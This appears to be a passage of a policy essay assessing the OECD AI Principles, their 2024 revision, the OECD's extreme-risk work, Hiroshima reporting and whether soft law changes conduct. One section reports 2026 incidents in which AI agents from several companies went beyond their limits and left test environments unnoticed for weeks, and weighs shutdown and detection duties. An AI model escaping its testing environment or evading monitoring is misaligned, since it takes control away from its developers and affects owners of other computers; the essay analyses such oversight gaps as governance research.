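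The argument is hard to reconcile with paragraph 51. Less than a month earlier, the OECD had justified 1.4(b) by the risk of losing control over AI, which in 2024 was about as hypothetical as any risk under discussion. Either the Principles cover such scenarios in a single qualified sentence, which is rather little, or they do not cover them and the OECD's other work has to.

### The OECD's other work on extreme risks

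That other work began well before the revision. On 20 October 2022, a month before the launch of ChatGPT, the OECD held a workshop with eleven outside experts, including staff from Anthropic, DeepMind and OpenAI. According to notes the OECD (2023) posted the following March, the experts agreed that future AI could pose critical and potentially existential risks that merited governments' attention. They expected AI systems that act directly on the world, for instance through the internet, to be an important milestone, and warned that such agents might not do what their users intended. They also suggested that the OECD develop standards on AI safety.

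The OECD acknowledged that it had chosen experts who worked on long-term risks, so their agreement does not represent opinion across the field. But the OECD had heard the case for addressing extreme risks about eighteen months before ministers revised the Principles.

In April 2023 the OECD set up its expert group on AI Futures. According to the OECD's *Expert Group on AI Futures Concept Note* (2023), the group was to study milestones in advanced AI, medium- and long-term risks and benefits, and possible policies. Through discussion, research and a survey of its members, it identified 21 potential benefits, 38 risks and 66 policy options, according to the OECD's summary of its fifth meeting (2024). The members then ranked these, and the OECD's *Assessing potential future artificial intelligence risks, benefits and policy imperatives* (2024) presented ten priority benefits and ten priority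 risks, among them sophisticated cyberattacks, concentration of power and incidents in critical systems. The report appeared in November 2024, six months after the revision. The group then planned to study particular priorities more closely, according to the OECD (2025).

The OECD and partners also opened a public consultation on AI risk thresholds on 26 July 2024, according to the OECD's *AI Risk & Accountability* page. In March 2025, Choi and Rogers wrote on the OECD's blog about growing interest in thresholds for governing frontier AI.

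This work shows that the OECD did not ignore extreme risks. It is a weaker answer to criticism of the Recommendation, because adherents committed themselves to the ten principles, not to the conclusions of an expert group or a consultation. If the AI Futures group ranks a danger among its top ten, a government can take no action without departing from anything it agreed to.

### Are other bodies better placed?

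The OECD itself has pointed to other institutions. In its advice to the UN's high-level advisory body on AI, the OECD (2024) presented its AI Futures group as a ready-made forum for studying cross-border risks. But it also wanted to avoid duplicating the AI safety summits and the International AI Safety Report, a scientific assessment that grew out of the first summit, and called them "credible options" for some of the functions the UN was considering.

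The best argument for this division of labour is that China is not an Adherent, and an agreement on the most dangerous systems would be badly incomplete without it. China did sign the British summit's declaration, which warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm". By mid-2026 the major powers were beginning to agree on this narrow subject, according to *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* (2026), a paper from the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, a Swiss training and research foundation. The paper cited frontier-risk frameworks that China and the United Arab Emirates had published.

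Yet the other bodies had not filled the gap either. Cass-Beggs and colleagues considered the summits insufficient, and new proposals kept coming. In January 2026, NYU CIC's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* advised the UN to pursue a framework that governments could negotiate and implement instead of "another declaration of principles". In July, Founding Fuel's *Why AI needs a new safety architecture* described a proposal for a global compact on extreme AI risks, with shared definitions and minimum safeguards.

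The timing also weakens the argument. Later in May 2024, at the Seoul summit, governments agreed to work together on common thresholds for severe AI risks. Several of them, including the United Kingdom, the United States and Japan, had just approved an OECD text that left out such thresholds. They may have wanted to keep the subject in one forum, but a sentence on thresholds in the Recommendation would not have stopped the summits from developing them, and all the Adherents would have endorsed the idea.

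### What 1.4(b) would require after the incidents of 2026

In 2026 the distinction between tangible and hypothetical risks became harder to defend. In August, Osmonbekov (2026) reported in Fortune that Meta had become the third major AI company, after Anthropic and OpenAI, to admit that its agents had gone beyond their limits. On 4 December, the OECD published *How can policymakers manage AI risks under uncertainty?*, in which Régis, Tiedrich and Bérubé, writing in a personal capacity, added Google to the companies whose agents had left their testing environments.

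Regulators usually assess a risk by its probability and severity. In their post, the three authors argued that nobody can estimate these with confidence for many new AI risks, because there is little history to go on and behaviour in tests does not always predict behaviour in use. Governments that wait for conclusive data may therefore act too late. The three argued that governments should instead make society less vulnerable, limit how far harm can spread and keep the ability to change course. This undermines the case for leaving uncertain dangers to foresight studies. It also creates a problem for the four-tier treaty, which depends on someone being able to judge how risky a system is.

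Principle 1.4(b) probably applies to an AI agent that leaves its test environment, even though the system is still under test. Principle 1.4(a) covers a system's "entire lifecycle", which the OECD defines to include testing. Leaving the environment is "undesired behaviour" on any normal reading, so showing that nobody was harmed would not exempt the developer.

The developer would then need a way to stop the agent, including any of its activity on other people's computers. The developer would also need to correct the fault before using the system again, and be able to retire the system if the correction failed. A shutdown procedure that works only inside the test environment would not be enough, because the agent would already have left it.

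Such a mechanism is of little use if nobody knows it is needed. The Washington Post's *AI models are breaking out of their cages. Their creators are scrambling* (2026) describes OpenAI staff who failed to notice for weeks what their models were doing in tests. Principle 1.4(b) does not address detection. The nearest provisions are in 1.5, under which AI actors should keep a system's processes traceable and manage its risks "on an ongoing basis". A strict reader could derive a duty to monitor agents from the two principles together, but a developer could equally argue that it had complied by keeping logs and reading them later.

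The text also does not specify when to stop. According to Parekh (2026), a newsletter writer citing Axios, OpenAI had by late September paused training of its most capable models for the second time since July. The pause fits the spirit of 1.4(b), but the clause did not require it and gives no guidance on when training may resume. OpenAI could equally have claimed to follow the Principles if it had continued training with a working shutdown procedure in place. The clause also does not require a developer to tell a government, or the owners of the affected computers, what happened. The OECD now uses the voluntary Hiroshima reporting framework to ask companies about their control of AI agents.

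### The next review

The revised Recommendation requires the OECD's digital committee to report to the Council again within five years of the revision, by May 2029, and at least every ten years after that. Some Adherents had asked for regular reviews because AI was changing so fast. In *Policymaker’s Guide to International AI Safety Coordination*, Digital Watch's summary of a conference session, Cormann similarly observes that AI advances much faster than traditional policy cycles.

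The Council can act before this deadline, as it did with the definition in 2023. Adding a threshold or a duty to test frontier models would be harder, because governments disagree much more about these than about a definition. As of early December 2026, the May 2024 wording was still in force.

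## Whether non-binding principles change conduct: the evidence up to 2026

Critics who doubt that the Principles affect conduct complain that nobody can enforce them and that their wording is too general for anyone to show a breach. A standard can have one of these faults without the other. The international standard for A4 paper is voluntary, but anyone with a ruler can check whether a sheet is 297 millimetres long. Many binding laws use general words like "reasonable" and leave judges to work out what those words require.

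The Principles are both vague and non-binding, and each fault makes the other worse. The 2024 text contains "as appropriate" seven times in ten principles, as well as "where technically feasible" and "consistent with the state of the art". These phrases allow for different precautions in different systems, since the Principles apply to both hospital diagnostic systems and music apps. Under a law, a regulator or a court eventually decides what was appropriate, and other companies can learn from the decision, but nobody has that job under the Recommendation.

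### A refused loan

If a bank's AI system refuses an applicant a loan, under principle 1.3 the bank should tell her that she was dealing with an AI system and enable her to challenge the result, but it should explain the reasons plainly only "where feasible and useful".

If the bank writes only that an automated assessment took account of her income, debts and payment history, she will struggle to show that it has departed from the principle. The bank can reply that its model combines hundreds of variables, so a fuller account was not feasible, or that more detail would not have been useful to her. The principle sets no deadline, assigns nobody to hear her challenge and does not require the bank to reconsider. If the bank had told her nothing, the breach would be obvious, but the Recommendation would still give her nowhere to complain.

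Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives a loan applicant a right to "clear and meaningful explanations of the role of the AI system" and of the main elements of the decision. The right covers most kinds of high-risk system, including credit scoring, if the decision significantly affects her and she considers that it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. Under Article 26 the bank must tell her that it is using such a system. "Clear and meaningful" is hardly more exact than the OECD's wording, but Article 85 lets her complain to a national authority, so the bank is not the only judge of whether its explanation was good enough. The EU's 2026 amendments postponed the obligations for high-risk systems, so someone refused a loan in December 2026 may not yet be able to rely on these provisions.

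In data protection, a court has made a vague duty firmer. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. In February 2025 the Court of Justice of the EU applied this wording to a case in which a mobile phone company had refused a customer in Austria a contract costing 10 euros a month after an automated credit check. It held that the customer was entitled to an intelligible explanation of how the system had used the personal data, and that a complex formula would not be enough. Because principle 1.3 is not binding, no court will interpret it in this way as a duty in its own right.

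### What the Adherents told the OECD

In their answers to the OECD's 2023 questionnaire, most governments that had signed up to the Principles reported good results, such as a foundation for national policy and closer alignment with other countries. But some had found the Principles hard to implement. Their main difficulty was turning the values-based ones into "practical, actionable measures", and limited technical knowledge and resources were also obstacles.

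Adherents also asked for help. Besides measures such as regulation, some wanted detailed guidelines, and several stressed the need to translate the Principles into technical standards and certification. Some also proposed a mechanism for monitoring and reporting on implementation, which suggests they did not think the existing policy database did this well enough.

The criticism is somewhat credible because the OECD sent the questionnaire to delegates on its own working party on AI governance, who had little reason to disparage the Principles. The sample was small, however, with one of the OECD's figures based on seventeen respondents and another on seven. Elsewhere the OECD wrote only "most", "several" and "some", so "several" could mean three or four governments. The OECD did not send the questionnaire to companies, whose conduct the values-based principles mostly concern.

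### The OECD.AI Index

The OECD has since added tools for measuring and guiding implementation. The OECD.AI Index measures implementation by governments, and the OECD (2026) published its technical paper on 19 February. In the paper's foreword, the OECD describes the index as a composite of 28 indicators. Its five components correspond to the five recommendations to governments.

The OECD calls the Index "uniquely anchored in the ten OECD AI Principles", but the Index has no component for any of the five values-based principles. A country could therefore score well on research, infrastructure and skills while its banks gave rejected applicants no explanation. The Index also covers only OECD members so far, which leaves out Adherents such as Brazil and Singapore.

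The Index can show officials where a country lags behind its neighbours, but even for the recommendations to governments, it cannot establish whether the Principles made a difference. A rich country with a large AI industry may score well even if the Recommendation had no influence on its policies. The first edition came out almost seven years after the Principles, so there is no earlier score to compare with. The OECD warns that the Index is neither a ranking nor "an absolute measure of implementation". It also advises caution when comparing years, because the indicators and data may change.

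Since 2021 the Center for AI and Digital Policy, a group outside the OECD, has rated countries in *Artificial Intelligence and Democratic Values* on 12 metrics of how well their AI policies fit democratic values. These ratings are closer to the subject of the values-based principles, but they still cover countries, not companies.

### What companies report

The Hiroshima reporting framework comes closer to showing how companies behave, because they describe their own practices in it. In 2023 the G7 produced a code of conduct for organisations developing advanced AI. According to Brookings, an American think tank, the G7 committed in March 2024 to monitoring voluntary use of the code with the OECD's support. The OECD launched the framework in February 2025. Organisations answer questions on seven themes, including risk evaluation, information security and incident management, and the OECD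 publishes the answers. The questions follow the G7 code but overlap a good deal with the OECD's principles on transparency, safety and accountability.

The OECD published 25 reports in 2025. Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Salesforce were among the first to report, according to Brookings' *HAIP Report Annex* (2026). In May 2026 the OECD introduced a second version of the reporting framework. It is simpler, partly to attract smaller companies, and includes questions on AI agents. The OECD's *Inside AI risk management* counts 31 reports under this version between June and September.

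More than 50 organisations had pledged to report when the OECD (2026) launched the second version. Amazon, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI were on the list, but Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and the best-known Chinese developers were not. Organisations can submit reports at any time, so a missing pledge does not prove a refusal. But the number of reports by September was well below the number of pledges. The list of pledges is also a poor guide to coverage of frontier AI, since it includes organisations such as RATP, which runs much of the public transport in Paris, and a preparatory school.

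The first detailed findings appeared on 1 December 2026 in the OECD's *Governing agentic AI*. Of the 31 organisations, 26 build or deploy AI agents. Twenty of these reported specific practices for identifying the risks of agents, and 16 described how they deal with agents in their risk management over a system's lifecycle. Only eight described assessing the whole setup, including the model and the tools, data and other systems that an agent can reach. This wider assessment matters because a model that is harmless in a chat window can do damage once it has passwords and a means of payment.

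Principle 1.5 calls for systematic risk management in every phase of a system's lifecycle. Ten of the 26 organisations did not describe how they apply this to agents, although they had volunteered to explain their practices and knew the public would read their answers. They may apply it without having written it down. Companies that did not volunteer may well do less.

According to the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, staff check that an organisation is in an eligible jurisdiction, that it has answered every question and that its links work, but they "will not assess or verify the substance of submissions". The OECD also says that taking part does not amount to compliance with any other framework.

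The reports let a journalist, a customer or an employee check what a company did against its published answers, which is much harder to do with a phrase like "as appropriate". The reports cannot show that the framework changed a company's behaviour, because the company may be describing what it was already doing. Answers from the same companies over several years would be better evidence, but the OECD changed the questions after the first round.

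### Guidance for companies and the unions' objection

The OECD published its *Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI* on 19 February 2026, the date given by Petterson, in *Analysis of the OECD Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI*. It is meant to help companies apply both the Principles and the OECD Guidelines for Multinational Enterprises, an older voluntary code on responsible business conduct. The OECD sets out six steps:

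1. Build responsible conduct into policies and management systems.
2. Identify and assess actual and potential harm.
3. Stop, prevent or reduce it.
4. Track the results.
5. Communicate what the company has done.
6. Provide a remedy, or help to provide one, where appropriate.

This is more practical than principle 1.3. The OECD counts financial institutions among the users of AI who should follow the steps, so the bank in the loan example would check whether its model treats some applicants unfairly, correct any unfairness and track the results. If it had wrongly refused someone, it would also consider how to put that right, which is not part of principle 1.3. But the bank may weigh the risks of its AI system against its other risks and deal with the other risks first.

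The guidance also connects the Principles to a complaints procedure. Governments that adhere to the Guidelines for Multinational Enterprises run offices called National Contact Points, where anyone can bring a case against a multinational company. A contact point offers mediation, must issue a final statement and can make recommendations, but it cannot order a bank to pay compensation or lend money. The complaint must concern the Guidelines, although the OECD expects the new guidance to inform the contact points' decisions. The procedure gives customers of a multinational bank somewhere to take a complaint, which partly answers the criticism that nobody can enforce the Principles.

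The Trade Union Advisory Committee (TUAC), which represents trade unions at the OECD, had supported the work on the OECD's AI guidance but was disappointed with the result. In *‘Risk-agnostic’ approach of new OECD AI guidance a missed opportunity for workers*, it objects that the OECD left out specific risks and what companies should do about them. Unions had hoped to compare a company's practice with a concrete standard and then negotiate over the gaps. TUAC considers the guidance, without such a standard, "little more than a collection of broadly available information". It also wanted the OECD to acknowledge collective bargaining as a way of regulating AI at work and to give workers a say in decisions about reducing risks.

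TUAC overstates the point when it complains that the guidance "makes no reference" to the risks workers face from AI in the workplace. In the first chapter, the OECD mentions workers monitored by AI systems and harmful labour practices in data enrichment, the human work of preparing data for AI. It also wants companies to consult people before major decisions and, where appropriate, involve them in identifying harm. But these are passing examples that do not tell an employer how much monitoring is excessive, and the role in identifying harm does not extend to choosing the remedy. OECD Watch made much the same complaint.

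The OECD says it took a "risk-agnostic approach to remain evergreen". This is a weak reason for leaving out a list, because the OECD could have published one as a set of examples, as in principle 1.5, and updated it. In its summary for businesses, the OECD advertises "comprehensive coverage of all risk areas" from the standards behind the guidance, but in practice a company has to look up much of the detail in those standards. OECD Watch reported that the OECD would also publish online models for particular risks and users, which could fill part of the gap.

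### Does soft law lead to binding law?

Defenders of soft law can point to how quickly governments agreed on the Principles and revised them. The 2019 text took a year from first decision to adoption, whereas the EU took more than three years to get from a proposal to the AI Act. Several major powers would probably have refused to sign a binding treaty in 2019. But governments can also weaken a non-binding text without any parliament's approval, as they did in 2024 by adding the words "where feasible and useful".

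Defenders also argue that soft law prepares the way for binding law. The OECD's definition of an AI system did this, but a definition imposes no duty by itself, so a fair test needs a principle that became a legal duty. The OECD's 1980 Privacy Guidelines show what good evidence looks like. Legislators cited the OECD's recommendation, and Australia's commitment to take part in it, in the preamble to Australia's Privacy Act 1988, so the statute itself shows that the OECD text was one of its sources.

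Evidence of that quality is hard to find for the AI Principles. The OECD's 2024 implementation report listed many laws and binding rules under the transparency principle, but several could not have come from it because they predate it. The EU adopted the GDPR in 2016, and Canada's directive on automated decisions by federal bodies took effect in April 2019, weeks before the OECD adopted the Principles. The report also cited Canada's proposed Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, which lapsed in January 2025 without becoming law.

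Spain's "Rider Law" of 2021 came after the OECD principles and fits principle 1.3 well, because it requires transparency about AI systems that influence working conditions. But it followed a Supreme Court ruling on the employment status of delivery riders, and the government negotiated it with unions and employers. The ruling and the negotiations explain the law without any OECD influence.

The AI Act contains duties on transparency, human oversight, robustness and record-keeping that resemble the OECD's values-based principles. In Recital 27, however, EU legislators credited the ethics guidelines of the Commission's expert group, which were also non-binding. The Act therefore supports the claim that soft law can prepare the way for binding law, but offers little evidence that the OECD's text did so. The Council of Europe's convention also turns principles such as transparency and accountability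 into obligations, but these too could have come from any of several similar sources.

Korea, which had already built the Principles into its national strategy, is probably the best candidate for a case in which they changed conduct. Its AI Basic Act took effect in January 2026. Companies must notify users in advance when a product uses generative AI or AI in certain high-impact areas, much as principle 1.3 recommends. The Act also provides that affected people should be able to get a clear explanation of the main criteria behind an AI system's result, as far as technically and reasonably possible, a qualification close to the OECD's "where feasible". However, the Korean parliament passed the law in December 2024, after the EU had finished the AI Act, so the Korean drafters had another model available.

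The argument is therefore plausible but unproven for the AI Principles. It may be too early to reject, since Australia's privacy law came eight years after the OECD's privacy guidelines and the AI Principles were only seven years old in 2026. Another OECD text, the Guidelines for Multinational Enterprises, has got further, and the OECD says legislators are increasingly making its due diligence expectations legal requirements.

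### The complaint that such frameworks burden innovation

Other critics think that such international frameworks do too much. *America's AI Action Plan*, published in July 2025, lists the OECD, the UN, the G7, the G20 and others as bodies that had proposed frameworks for governing AI. In it, the White House complained that too many of these efforts had advocated "burdensome regulations" or vague codes of conduct that promoted cultural agendas at odds with American values, or had been influenced by Chinese companies.

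The White House did not specify which of these faults it found in the OECD's work. The charges of burdensome regulation and Chinese influence fit the Principles badly, since they are voluntary, recommendation 2.3 asks governments to encourage innovation and competition, and China is not an Adherent. The charge of vagueness is fairer, and critics who want much stricter rules make it too.

A voluntary text can still create costs for companies once customers or legislators require them to follow it. In its due diligence guidance, the OECD notes that business customers increasingly consider AI risk management when they buy, and accepts that small companies may struggle with the costs of due diligence. It argues that responsible practice attracts customers and investors and "can actually accelerate growth". That may be true for a company selling to cautious banks and hospitals, but the argument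 is general, and a comparison of measured costs and gains would be more convincing.

American officials have since opposed international control more firmly. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance of AI". Kratsios had spoken in support of the OECD Principles in Paris in 2019. The two positions are compatible because the Recommendation gives the OECD no control over anyone. The action plan also did not call for the United States to withdraw from the Recommendation. American companies remained involved too. By May 2026, companies including Amazon, Microsoft, OpenAI and Salesforce had pledged to report under the new version of the Hiroshima framework.
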